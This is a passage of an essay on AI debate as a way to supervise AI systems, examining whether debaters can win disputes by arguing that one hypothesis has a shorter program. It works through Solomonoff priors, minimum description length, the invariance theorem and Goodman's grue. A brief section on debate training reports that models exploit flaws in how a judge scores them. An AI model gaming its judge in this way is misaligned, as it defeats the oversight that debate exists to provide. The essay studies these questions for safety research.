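# Simplicity priors and description-length arguments in AI debate

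## What it means to debate which hypothesis is simpler

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for their supervisors to answer directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for rival answers, and a weaker person or model, the judge, decides which of them wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea as a way to train AI systems that may come to know far more than the people who train them.

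A debate is easier to settle when one debater has a fact wrong, because the other can point out the error. In some disputes, though, both answers fit every known fact, and the debaters disagree about which answer is simpler. This matters because people commonly hold that when two explanations fit equally well, the simpler one is more likely to be true. One way to measure simplicity is to write each explanation as a program and count the bits. This method comes from algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics and computer science that measures information by the length of computer programs. A judge who could not assess the explanations might still be able to count the bits, but it is not obvious that the judge could rely on the count.

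### The debate game

In the debate game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, so each tries only to maximise its own chance of winning.

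The hope that these rules will lead to honesty depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, since the rules themselves don't make a debater honest. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as an empirical matter, which may hold for some judges and questions and fail for others. Where it holds, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible, because the opponent gains by exposing anything else.

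Suppose Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. They never list all the considerations, such as Bali's beaches or the pleasant Alaskan summer. The full case for an answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single path down it. The judge can learn something about the whole tree from that path only because two strong opponents chose it. Similarly, an amateur can watch one game of Go between professionals and learn from the final score who is probably the better player, without understanding the moves.

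Counting primes is a cleaner example. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below x, a number so large that the judge cannot count them. So Alice must also say how many lie below x/2, which splits her claim into one count for the lower half and one for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and so on until they disagree about one number, which the judge tests for primality. For a million numbers this takes about twenty rounds, and until then the judge only has to add and subtract.

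Recursive debate splits a claim into subclaims, then keeps splitting the disputed subclaim until the judge can decide it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) still describes the method this way, although much of the theory since 2018 has dealt with cases where the debaters cannot find the flaw they are supposed to isolate.

The debate has to narrow to something the judge can see for certain. In the first experiment with the game, Irving and colleagues showed two AI players an image of a handwritten digit. The players committed to rival labels and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake one. With six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time, while the same classifier, given six random pixels, named the right digit only 59.4% of the time. Without the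 pixels, the honest player would have had no evidence to show the judge.

The judge must also be able to follow how the pieces fit back together. Zooming in on one consideration works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but Irving and colleagues leave open whether it gives the right outcome in general. Arguments that rely on many weak pieces of evidence are awkward, because refuting one piece proves little. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other debater has overstated its strength. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, so debates about prior probabilities may be hard to judge too.

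Results with real judges are mixed so far. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The human judges were not experts in the subject, and about half of them began with a mistaken general belief about it. They picked the true claim 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single model argued for one assigned answer instead, accuracy did not improve. Weaker AI models acting as judges did not improve by a comparable amount in most settings, and some did worse after the debate than before.

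Developers can also use the game for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Alice offers a solution to a problem, Bob criticises it, Alice rebuts the criticism and a judge decides. Carro and colleagues consider this training a promising use of debate because it makes models less prone to exploit flaws in how a judge scores them, though they regard that exploitation as an open problem. All of this evidence comes from questions with a known right answer, and judging a dispute about simplicity may be a rather different task.

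### When both answers fit the facts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* opens with a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. These facts rule out six oranges, but they don't determine whether the shopper bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or some other combination that comes to $10. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Contrastive underdetermination, where the evidence that supports one theory also supports a rival, matters most for debate. It may be temporary, as when looking in the shopping bag would settle the question, or permanent, if no possible evidence would distinguish the rivals.

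People resolve such cases all the time without noticing. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) imagine Fred walking past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. He expects the next house to be number 4, although it would be number 5 if the houses were numbered by primes (counting 1 as a prime, as mathematicians once did). His companion Scott knows that the next house is number 5, but even Scott may reasonably suspect that number 4 is missing for some reason before he concludes that the houses are numbered by primes.

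Occam's razor is the principle behind Fred's expectation: accept the simplest explanation that fits the data. To see what could justify it, one needs to separate two things that evidence and prior opinion contribute to a belief. Call a candidate explanation a hypothesis if it is precise enough to assign probabilities to observations. Its prior is its probability before anyone takes the evidence into account, and its posterior is its probability afterwards. For two hypotheses H1 and H2 and data D, Bayes' theorem gives

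posterior odds = (prior of H1 / prior of H2) × (P(D | H1) / P(D | H2))

where P(D | H1) stands for the probability of the data if H1 is true. The posterior odds are the posterior of H1 divided by the posterior of H2. On the right, the ratio of priors multiplies a ratio that compares how strongly each hypothesis predicted what actually happened.

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam’s Razor*, argues that data can favor a simpler theory even when the priors don't. Take the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. Most people say that each number is the previous one plus 4, so that 15 and 19 come next. But replacing each number x with −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11 also produces the sequence exactly, and predicts −19.9 and then 1043.8. MacKay compares two general theories, "add some whole number" and "apply some cubic formula with fractions in it", and gives them equal priors. He lets the whole number and the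 starting value range from −50 to 50, and gives the fractions similar limits. The first theory then assigns the observed sequence a probability of about 0.0001, and the cubic theory about 2.5 × 10⁻¹², so the odds favor addition by about forty million to one. The cubic theory assigns this sequence a lower probability because it spreads its probability over many more possible sequences.

This does not settle every dispute about simplicity. MacKay's cubic theory loses because it leaves its fractions open. Suppose a debater instead defends the exact cubic rule, with every fraction filled in and a starting value of −1. That rule predicts −1, 3, 7, 11 with certainty, and so does "start at −1 and keep adding 4". The second ratio in the odds formula is now 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. The penalty for the fractions is now part of the prior, so the debaters have to argue about how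 probable such a specific rule was before anyone saw the numbers.

### Counting simplicity in bits

A prior that favours simple hypotheses needs a measure of simplicity, and the usual choice is description length. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that a coffee mug with a word printed on it is more complex than the same mug without the word, because an exact description of it is longer. Similarly, a number made of one thousand 9s has a thousand digits, but "one thousand 9s in a row" describes it completely in about two dozen characters. A thousand digits picked at random have no such short description. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is short, but it fits so many numbers that it doesn't identify any particular one.

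A description language is the code or programming language in which someone writes hypotheses and counts their length. The description length of a hypothesis H in language A is the number of bits it takes to write H in that language:

L_A(H) = length(p), where p is the program that states H in A.

Programs need something to run on. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. Most such machines do one job. A universal machine can do every job that any of them can, because it accepts a coded description of another machine and then imitates it. If a machine T turns the input y into the output T(y), a universal machine U does the same once it has the code for T:

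U(code for T, y) = T(y).

An ordinary computer is a universal machine as long as it never runs out of memory. It can run an interpreter, which is a program that runs programs written in another language. Interpreters make it possible to compare program lengths across languages.

Any object has endlessly many descriptions, most of them needlessly long, so the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov took the shortest. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written as a string of bits, is the length of the shortest program that makes the universal machine U produce it:

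K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

The description length of x depends on both x and the machine U. A different machine may give a different length, and can even change which of two hypotheses has the shorter description.

Ray Solomonoff, who founded the field in the 1960s, turned length into probability. The Solomonoff prior gives every program p the weight

w(p) = 2^(−length(p)).

A three-bit program has a weight of 1/8 and a four-bit program 1/16, with each extra bit halving the weight. A program's weight is also the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. (No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.) The prior probability of seeing data that begin with x is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with x. Rathmanner and Hutter note that the shortest of these programs dominates the sum, so the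 total is roughly 2^(−K(x)).

This prior is attractive because it derives a preference for short programs from an assumption that seems to contain no preference. If all 32 five-bit strings are equally likely inputs, a three-bit program has probability 4/32, or 1/8, because four of those strings begin with it. A five-bit program matches only one string, so its probability is 1/32. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor. A sceptic can answer that the assumption is neutral only about the inputs of one particular machine, which somebody had to choose.

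One can argue for some preference for shorter programs without appealing to coin flips. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most a hundred programs can have a probability of 1% or higher, at most a thousand can have 0.1% or higher, and so on. Since there are infinitely many programs, the very long ones must eventually become very improbable. This holds on any machine, but it is a weak constraint. A prior could still rise with length for the first million bits and fall only after that, so the argument doesn't help a judge compare a hypothesis of 8 bits with one of 20.

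### A sensor that has always read 0

Suppose a sensor has sent one reading a day for 60 days, and every reading was 0. Alice says that the sensor always reads 0. Bob says that it reads 0 through day 60 and 1 afterwards. Both hypotheses give the 60 readings a probability of 1, so only the priors can favor one over the other. In a description language we'll call language A, Alice's program is 8 bits long and Bob's is 20. Alice's program needs only an instruction to keep printing 0, while Bob's also needs a date and a branch that makes the output depend on whether that date has passed.

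Waiting a day for another reading would decide between Alice and Bob. But if the sensor reads 0 on day 61, a new Bob can say that the switch happens after day 61, which fits all 61 readings. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this problem the new riddle of induction. The evidence so far supports generalisations that disagree radically about what comes next. The judge may also be unable to wait, because someone may need to choose now whether to rely on tomorrow's reading.

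The method that worked for the primes does not work for the readings. Alice says that the 60 readings add up to 0, and Bob agrees. They also agree about days 1 to 30, days 31 to 60, and any one of those days the judge might name. They disagree only about day 61, whose reading nobody has revealed.

Each debater can show the judge a program for their hypothesis. If Alice's program is 12 bits shorter than Bob's, her hypothesis is thousands of times more probable under the Solomonoff prior. Alice wins if the judge accepts this argument, but it raises three questions. The first is which language the debaters should count the bits in, since Bob may know of one in which his program is shorter. The second is who can check the count, since Bob may insist that his hypothesis has a shorter program than the one he has shown. The third is whether, when the programs run to millions of bits and no judge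 could read them, the debaters can split the claim that one is shorter into parts that a person can decide.

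## How a difference in length changes the verdict

When the priors in Bayes' theorem are Solomonoff weights, their ratio becomes a single power of 2:

posterior odds of H1 over H2 = 2^(L(H2) − L(H1)) × P(D | H1) / P(D | H2)

Here L(H) is the description length of H in the description language the debaters have agreed on. Alice's 8-bit program and Bob's 20-bit program both fit the sensor's readings perfectly, so the odds for Alice are 2^12 × 1, or 4096 to 1. If these were the only two possible hypotheses, Alice's would have a probability of about 99.98%.

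Small differences in program length change these odds a lot. An ordinary text file uses 8 bits for each letter, so Alice's lead is one and a half letters. Leuenberger (2025), in *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor; Upgrading Theoretical Physicists' Methodology*, points out that a gap of 30 bits, less than four letters, gives odds of about a billion to one. If Bob shortens his program by 10 bits, Alice's odds fall from 4096 to 1 to 4 to 1.

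Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

log2(posterior odds) = L(H2) − L(H1) + log2( P(D | H1) / P(D | H2) )

Brevity and predictive success are both measured in bits, so a hypothesis's advantage in one can offset its disadvantage in the other.

### Paying for the hypothesis and for its errors

Statisticians call the same trade-off minimum description length, a principle Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Any regularity in data, even a statistical one, allows a shorter description of the data. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of a 10,000-bit string that has about four times as many 0s as 1s but is otherwise random, and that can be compressed to roughly 7,200 bits.

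A two-part code describes the data in two steps, first stating a hypothesis and then stating the data with its help. The total length is

L(H) + L(D | H), where L(D | H) = −log2 P(D | H).

A two-part description states the hypothesis and then encodes the data using it. The second part takes 3 bits if the hypothesis gave the data a probability of 1/8, and none if it predicted the data with certainty. Suppose someone fits a curve to a handful of points. A polynomial that passes through all of them leaves no errors to record, but its many coefficients make the first part long. A straight line has a short first part but may leave large errors, which lengthen the second. The curve with the shortest total description is usually somewhere in between.

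Choosing the shortest total is the same as choosing the hypothesis with the highest posterior, as long as the prior is P(H) = 2^(−L(H)). Substituting this prior gives

L(H) + L(D | H) = −log2 P(H) − log2 P(D | H) = −log2( P(H) × P(D | H) ).

By Bayes' theorem, the product in the last bracket is the posterior of H multiplied by P(D). Since P(D) is the same for every hypothesis, a shorter total length means a higher posterior. Alice's total is 8 + 0 bits and Bob's is 20 + 0, so the 12-bit difference makes Alice's hypothesis 2^12 = 4096 times as probable as Bob's.

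*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) notes that −log2 P(D | H) need not be a whole number, although a method called arithmetic coding comes close to it over a long sequence. It also notes that a hypothesis with a continuous parameter, such as the exact bias of a coin, has no code length until someone decides how precisely to write the parameter. A debater who writes 0.7 has fewer digits to count than one who writes 0.70314.

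Prequential coding scores a hypothesis by its predictions as they come in. Before each observation the forecaster gives a probability to every possible outcome, and then pays a loss that depends on the probability of what happened:

total loss = −Σ log2 q(d_t | d_1, …, d_(t−1))

where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to observation d_t after seeing the earlier ones. A prediction made with certainty costs nothing if it comes true, while a prediction of 1/2 costs one bit and a prediction of 1/4 costs two. For a fixed hypothesis, the losses add up to −log2 P(D | H), because the probabilities of successive observations multiply. The second half of a two-part code is therefore a running score of predictions.

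The two codes differ when the forecaster learns along the way. Nobody then has to write down the coin's bias in advance, but not knowing it adds to the loss by making early predictions poor. Laplace's rule sets the probability of a 1 at (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of observations so far + 2). On the sequence 0, 0, 1 it gives the actual outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, for a total loss of about 3.6 bits. A forecaster who used the observed frequency would have given the final 1 a probability of zero, which Grünwald points out would make the loss infinite. On the sensor's 60 zeros, Laplace's rule loses 5.9 bits in all, and it gives a 1 on day 61 a probability of 1/62.

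Prequential scoring might suit a judge well, because the judge needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, not the programs. But it cannot separate Alice's hypothesis from Bob's, since both predicted all 60 readings perfectly. It also requires the judge to get the forecasts before the outcomes. In *The Relativity of Induction*, Muhlstein (2020) proves that for any finite data and any prediction, some hypothesis fits the data and makes that prediction. Bob wrote the number 60 into his program after seeing 60 zeros. If he had been required to commit on day 1, he would have had no reason to pick 60.

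### How much data a 12-bit lead is worth

Suppose now that the debate is about a coin. Alice says it is fair, and Bob correctly says it lands heads 70% of the time. Bob's program is 12 bits longer because it has to state the bias.

Each head favours Bob by log2(0.7/0.5), or 0.485 bits. Each tail favours Alice by log2(0.5/0.3), or 0.737 bits. Since 70% of the tosses are heads, Bob gains on average

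0.7 × 0.485 − 0.3 × 0.737 ≈ 0.119 bits per toss.

He needs about 101 tosses (12 / 0.119) to catch up. If exactly 70% of the tosses come up heads, the odds change as follows.

| Tosses | Bits Bob has gained | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4096 to 1 for Alice |
| 50 | 5.9 | 67 to 1 for Alice |
| 100 | 11.9 | 1.1 to 1 for Alice |
| 200 | 23.7 | 3,400 to 1 for Bob |
| 300 | 35.6 | 13 million to 1 for Bob |

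With a real coin, Bob's gain after 101 tosses will often be 5 or 6 bits above or below 12, so either debater may be ahead. After 300 tosses, this variation hardly affects who is ahead.

For any pair of hypotheses, the number of observations the longer one needs to catch up is roughly the gap in length divided by its average gain per observation. If the coin's true bias were 0.51 and Bob's hypothesis specified that value, he would gain only about 0.0003 bits per toss and would need more than 41,000 tosses to make up the same 12 bits. With the sensor, the gain is zero through day 60, so those readings would not help Bob, but a single 1 on day 61 would refute Alice's hypothesis.

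Simplicity settles a dispute only while data are scarce relative to the difference in description length. Before arguing over a 12-bit difference, debaters would do well to check whether an afternoon of coin tossing would produce enough data to outweigh it.

### Solomonoff's convergence bound

Solomonoff proved that a predictor M using his prior cannot keep making bad predictions forever if some program generates the data. If program p generates the data, the probability M assigns to the data includes p's weight, 2^(−length(p)), so it is never lower than that. M's total prediction loss is therefore at most length(p) bits, no matter how much data there is.

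Sterkenburg (2026) gives the general version in *Solomonoff induction*. If a predictor averages over a pool of hypotheses and hypothesis i starts with weight w(i), then on any sequence the predictor's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log2 w(i). Over the sensor's whole life, M loses at most 8 bits if Alice is right about the sensor and at most 20 if Bob is right.

Rathmanner and Hutter state the bound in terms of probabilities. For a sequence that a program generates without any randomness,

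Σ (1 − M(x_t | x_<t)) ≤ K(x) × ln 2

where M(x_t | x_<t) is the probability that M gave to the correct reading on day t, K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the whole infinite sequence, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Alice's program shows that K is at most 8 if she is right, so the sum can't exceed 5.5. Every day on which M gives the correct reading less than an even chance adds more than 1/2 to this sum, so there can be at most 11 such days. If Bob is right, there can be at most 27. A similar bound covers random processes like the coin: the expected squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones add up to less than K(μ) × ln 2 plus a constant, where μ is the true distribution.

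Since the total error is finite, M's predictions must eventually become good, assuming only that the data come from some computable process. But this limits the number of mistakes, not when they happen, so M could still be wrong on day 61. For single predictions, Rathmanner and Hutter estimate that after n identical readings, M gives a break in the pattern a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)). M therefore gives a break a higher probability after 1,000,000 readings than after 982,093, because 982,093 takes longer to describe.

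### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that the Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of universal machine and that no program can compute it. Defenders have a standard reply to each objection. They say that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate, and that programs can approximate the prior, for instance by searching for short programs up to a time limit. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that defenders cannot give both replies at once.

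The argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any approximation that a computer can run, we can define a sequence that starts with a 0 and then always continues with the opposite of the bit to which the approximation assigns the higher probability. A program can generate this sequence by running the approximation. Yet the approximation never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, no matter how many bits it has already received. For every computable approximation, there is therefore a computable pattern that it cannot learn.

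Two approximations with different blind spots are not guaranteed to converge. Neth adds a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which implies that at least one of the two must give some probability to their moving towards maximal disagreement as they receive the same evidence. Alice and Bob also rely on a kind of approximation in a debate, because they can compare only the programs they have found. So if Bob objects to the description language, Alice cannot simply answer that the choice will stop mattering in the long run.

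One solution is to admit only approximations that agree on which sequences are possible. Neth replies that this rules out some computable patterns in advance, which the Solomonoff prior was supposed to avoid. That may matter little in a debate, where the judge wants an answer to one question and does not need a universal learner. A defender might also say that their real prior is the Solomonoff prior and that they use the approximation only to calculate. Neth grants that this would work, but doubts that a physical agent can hold an uncomputable prior. People who regard priors as personal opinions will not be surprised by permanent disagreement, but they have given up the idea that anyone else must accept the ratio of 4096 to 1.

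Solomonoff suggested treating the prior as a gold standard that practical methods should approximate as closely as they can. Sterkenburg objects that this advice gives almost no guidance. For any prediction method a computer can run, one can choose a universal machine and a time limit that make the method count as an approximation, so the advice would rule out nothing until someone had argued for a particular machine.

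### One program or all of them

Alice's odds of 4096 to 1 compare only two programs. The full Solomonoff prior sums the weights of all programs that produce the relevant output, so an output can be probable because a short program produces it or because many programs do.

Adding up the weights of all of a hypothesis's programs, instead of using only the shortest, can reverse a ranking. Suppose hypothesis A has a single program of 10 bits, while hypothesis B has sixteen programs of 12 bits each. Judged by the shortest program, A is ahead by 4 to 1. The sum gives A a weight of 1/1024 and B a weight of 16/4096, or 1/256, so B is ahead by 4 to 1.

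For finite outputs there is a limit to this effect. Levin's coding theorem, which Leuenberger reviews, puts the total weight m(x) of all programs that print x and then stop within a fixed factor of the weight of the shortest:

2^(−K(x)) ≤ m(x) < 2^(−K(x) + c)

The constant c depends on the machine, not on x. A gap larger than c is therefore safe, but a gap of 12 bits may not be. Sterkenburg notes that for data that continue indefinitely, such as the sensor readings, the shortest program and the sum do not match even up to a constant.

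The difference matters most when the debate is about what will happen next. Many programs print sixty 0s followed by a 1. One might return to 0 on day 62, and another might alternate from then on. Suppose 64 such programs have 20 bits each, and Alice's 8-bit program is the only one worth counting on her side. Her odds for day 61 are then 64:1, compared with 4096:1 against just one of those programs. A two-part code would miss this because it selects a single hypothesis. So the debaters should establish early whether they disagree about an explanation or a prediction.

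The link between shortness and probability is also weaker when the process behind the data is less powerful than a universal machine. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) studies computable processes that seldom produce some very simple patterns. For one such process, predictions based on complexity were right only 63% of the time. The paper concludes that a simpler hypothesis is still often more probable, but that exceptions are not rare, which somewhat weakens the case for preferring simplicity.

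### Are short hypotheses more likely to be true?

Everything so far takes the prior for granted. A sceptic can accept all the arithmetic and still ask why being short should make a hypothesis more probable.

The coin-flipping argument for the prior has a weakness here. It favours a three-bit program because several longer strings begin with it, but the machine ignores the extra bits, so a critic can say that these strings are one hypothesis counted several times. Leuenberger takes this objection seriously and offers a different argument, in the form of an election. Only complete programs, whose every bit the machine reads, may vote. They must all have the same very large length n, and each gets one vote. Short programs are excluded altogether. A program votes for prediction a if it prints the past observations o followed by a, and for prediction b if it prints o followed by b. Leuenberger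 proves that

votes for a / votes for b ≈ 2^(K(ob) − K(oa))

so the long programs side with the short ones. The reason is fairly intuitive. One can build a long program from a short one by adding a small routine that makes the machine read up to n bits and then filling the remaining space with arbitrary bits. If the short program is one bit shorter, there is room for one more arbitrary bit, which doubles the number of long programs one can build. The harder part of the proof shows that other kinds of long program can change the totals only by a constant factor. (The length n must also not secretly encode information about either prediction.)

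The theorem improves on the coin-flip argument, but it doesn't settle the dispute. A fixed share of the programs it counts are still short programs with filler, so the critic can still object that one hypothesis is being counted many times. The constant factor could cancel a gap as small as 12 bits. The result also relies on a very simple reference language, the lambda calculus, which Leuenberger defends partly by appeal to common sense. Above all, giving every program equal weight is an assumption. The theorem shows how many programs make each prediction, but inferring what the world will do from that count requires a further premise.

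Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity is what makes Solomonoff's predictor reliable. The predictor is reliable because it gives some positive weight to every hypothesis in its pool. The bound of −log2 w(i) holds for any such weights, including weights that favour some long programs over short ones. A predictor that gave Bob's program a weight of 1/2 would also have a convergence guarantee. So the convergence of Solomonoff's predictor is not evidence that short hypotheses are more likely to be true.

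Grünwald defends Occam's razor as a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. He favors it because flexible hypotheses fit small samples too easily. He cites an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt that compared two formulas from psychology, Fechner's and Stevens's, which relate the physical intensity of a stimulus to how strong it seems. Each has two adjustable numbers, but Stevens's formula can fit more patterns. The experiment used Fechner's formula to generate many samples of four data points each. Stevens's formula still fitted the data better in 67% of the trials, so anyone who went by fit alone would have picked the wrong formula that often.

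The strategy can succeed even if the truth is complicated. Grünwald considers data that follow an exponential curve, which no polynomial matches exactly. Minimum description length selects a simple polynomial when there are few data points and more complicated ones as the data accumulate. The selected polynomials get closer and closer to the true curve, without anyone having to believe that the curve is a polynomial.

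The philosopher Kevin Kelly defends the preference for simplicity on different grounds, based on how often an inquirer has to change their mind. Someone who says "always 0" until a 1 appears will retract that claim at most once if the sensor switches for good. Someone who predicts a switch too early may have to withdraw the prediction when the zeros continue, and then change their mind again when the 1 arrives. Preferring the simplest hypothesis keeps the worst-case number of reversals low, whether or not that hypothesis is probable.

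On either of these views, Alice is right to keep predicting 0, and Bob can still deny that his hypothesis is four thousand times less likely to be true than hers. Alice's prediction may be enough for a judge who only needs a working assumption about tomorrow's reading. But if a wrong prediction would be disastrous, the judge also needs to know whether the chance of a switch is one in four thousand or one in ten.

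## Why the length depends on the description language

Alice's program is 12 bits shorter than Bob's when both are written in language A. Bob can ask why they should use that language, especially if he knows one in which his program is shorter. Alice's natural reply is to cite a theorem that limits how much the length of the shortest program can differ between two languages. The theorem is easy to prove, but the limit is usually much larger than 12 bits.

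### The invariance theorem

Let K_A(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of x measured in language A. The invariance theorem says that for any two languages A and B that run on universal machines, there is a number c(A,B) such that for every object x

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c(A,B).

The proof takes a few lines. Since A can express any computation, someone can write an interpreter for B in it. Call this interpreter v. Putting v in front of any B-program p gives an A-program that does whatever p does:

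U_A(vp) = U_B(p).

Let p be the shortest B-program for x, so that its length is K_B(x). Then vp produces x in language A and has length(v) + K_B(x) bits. The shortest A-program for x cannot be longer than that, so the theorem holds with c(A,B) = length(v).

This number, the translation constant, does not depend on x, because the interpreter contains nothing about x. Swapping the languages gives another constant, c(B,A), which is the length of an interpreter for A written in B, and it may be quite different.

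Solomonoff (1964), Kolmogorov (1965) and Chaitin (1966) found the theorem independently, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). Solomonoff called the interpreter the "translation instructions" from one machine to the other. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) recounts that Kolmogorov doubted anyone could pick a single language without being arbitrary. But he expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Since a novel takes millions of bits to describe, a difference that small would leave the complexity of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes.

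A judge, however, has to compare two hypotheses, and two very long programs can differ by very little. Applying the theorem once to each hypothesis gives a limit on how much the difference can change:

[K_A(H2) − K_A(H1)] − [K_B(H2) − K_B(H1)] ≤ c(A,B) + c(B,A).

If one hypothesis has a shorter description than another in one language, it is therefore certain to have the shorter description in the other language only if the difference in length exceeds the sum of the two constants. If the constants add up to 100 bits, the prior odds in the two languages can differ by a factor of up to 2^100.

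Bauwens and colleagues call a result robust if it still holds when every complexity changes by a bounded amount. Many theorems about Kolmogorov complexity are robust, but the claim "Alice's hypothesis is simpler than Bob's" is not. In their example, every object has an even complexity on some universal machines and an odd one on others, so whether a hypothesis takes 8 bits or 9 depends on the machine.

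### The sensor in another language

Language B has Bob's switch built in as a primitive, so programmers can use it without defining it. In B, the symbol P stands for a reading of 0 through day 60 and 1 afterwards, and Q stands for 1 through day 60 and 0 afterwards. Bob's program only has to keep printing P, so it is 8 bits long. Alice's program is 20 bits long because it needs a date and a branch to print P through day 60 and Q afterwards. Suppose nobody can shorten any of these programs.

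| Language | "Always 0" (Alice) | "Switch after day 60" (Bob) | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 bits | 20 bits | 4096 to 1 for Alice |
| B | 20 bits | 8 bits | 4096 to 1 for Bob |

The odds have changed by a factor of 2^24, or about 17 million, even though the sensor has not changed and both hypotheses still predict all 60 readings.

The invariance theorem still holds, and it gives a lower bound on the constants. Bob's hypothesis takes 20 bits in A and 8 in B, so 20 ≤ 8 + c(A,B), and c(A,B) must be at least 12. Alice's hypothesis takes 20 bits in B and 8 in A, so c(B,A) must also be at least 12. The constant c(A,B) is this large because an interpreter for B written in A has to define P, which takes the same date and branch that made Bob's program long in A.

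### Goodman's grue

Goodman made the same point about ordinary words when he posed the new riddle of induction in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for the next one.

Most people feel that grue is a more complicated idea than green because its definition, unlike green's, refers to what people have already observed. Goodman answered by adding a second word, bleen, for things that are blue if already observed and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if already observed, and bleen otherwise", so to them green would be the contrived word. P and Q are related to 0 and 1 in the same way.

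Neth applies this argument to the Solomonoff prior. In Python, a program that prints 0 forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten 0s and then 1s takes six. But this comparison depends on which operations are basic in Python, and it reverses on what Neth calls a "gruesome" universal machine. The Solomonoff prior doesn't include a reason to prefer the natural machine, so it cannot by itself justify expecting another 0 after ten 0s.

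Alice might object that she can tell a 0 from a 1 by looking at the display but would need a calendar to tell a P from a Q. A speaker of B could reply that they recognise P directly and need the calendar to work out whether it is a 0. I doubt that this symmetry extends to real equipment, because a device would need an internal clock to show P but not to show 0. That is a good reason to favour Alice, but it is about sensors, and she could give it without counting any bits. It would also fail if the sensor ran on a 60-day trial licence, in which case P would be a sensible primitive for describing it.

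Goodman broke the tie by looking at how people have used the words. They have relied on "green" in many past predictions and hardly ever on "grue", so he called "green" better entrenched. But this makes the choice depend on the history of a community's language, which one cannot find by measuring programs.

### How long real interpreters are

The sensor example was built so that its constants are at least 12 bits. For real languages, someone has to write the interpreter and count its bits. In *Binary Lambda Calculus*, Tromp does this for a very small programming language designed to make Kolmogorov complexity concrete. Its programs are bit strings that encode expressions of the lambda calculus, a system in which everything is a function.

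| Program in Tromp's language | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| Prints exactly 65,536 ones | 55 |
| Lists which numbers are prime, forever | 167 |
| Runs any program in the language itself | 232 |
| Same, for a version that reads and writes bytes | 355 |
| Runs any program in Brainfuck (uses the byte version) | 829 |

Even though Brainfuck is a deliberately minimal language with eight commands, its interpreter takes about five times as many bits as a complete program for the primes. Tromp leaves the reverse interpreter, written in Brainfuck, as an exercise, so only one of the two constants has a measured size.

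The differences in length between rival hypotheses are often much smaller. If a rival adds one exception to a rule, its program must specify where the exception occurs. That takes about 15 bits for one day in a century, or about 20 for one number below a million, plus some bits for the branch. An 829-bit constant is many times larger and could obscure such a difference. In the earlier coin example, Bob would need about 7,000 tosses to make up 829 bits.

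These constants are upper limits, so the actual disagreement about a particular pair of hypotheses may be much smaller. If both debaters write their programs in Brainfuck and run them through the same interpreter, its 829 bits are added to both lengths and cancel. But either hypothesis may also have a shorter program that avoids the interpreter. The judge can use the limit to bound the error in the comparison, but has to examine the programs to find its actual size.

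### Lasting damage from a bad language

A predictor keeps receiving data whatever it believes, and a poor choice of language adds at most the translation constant to its total loss. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this limit does not hold for an agent that acts on its predictions.

AIXI is an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It starts with a Solomonoff prior over every environment a computer could simulate, and at each step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and those further in the future count for less.

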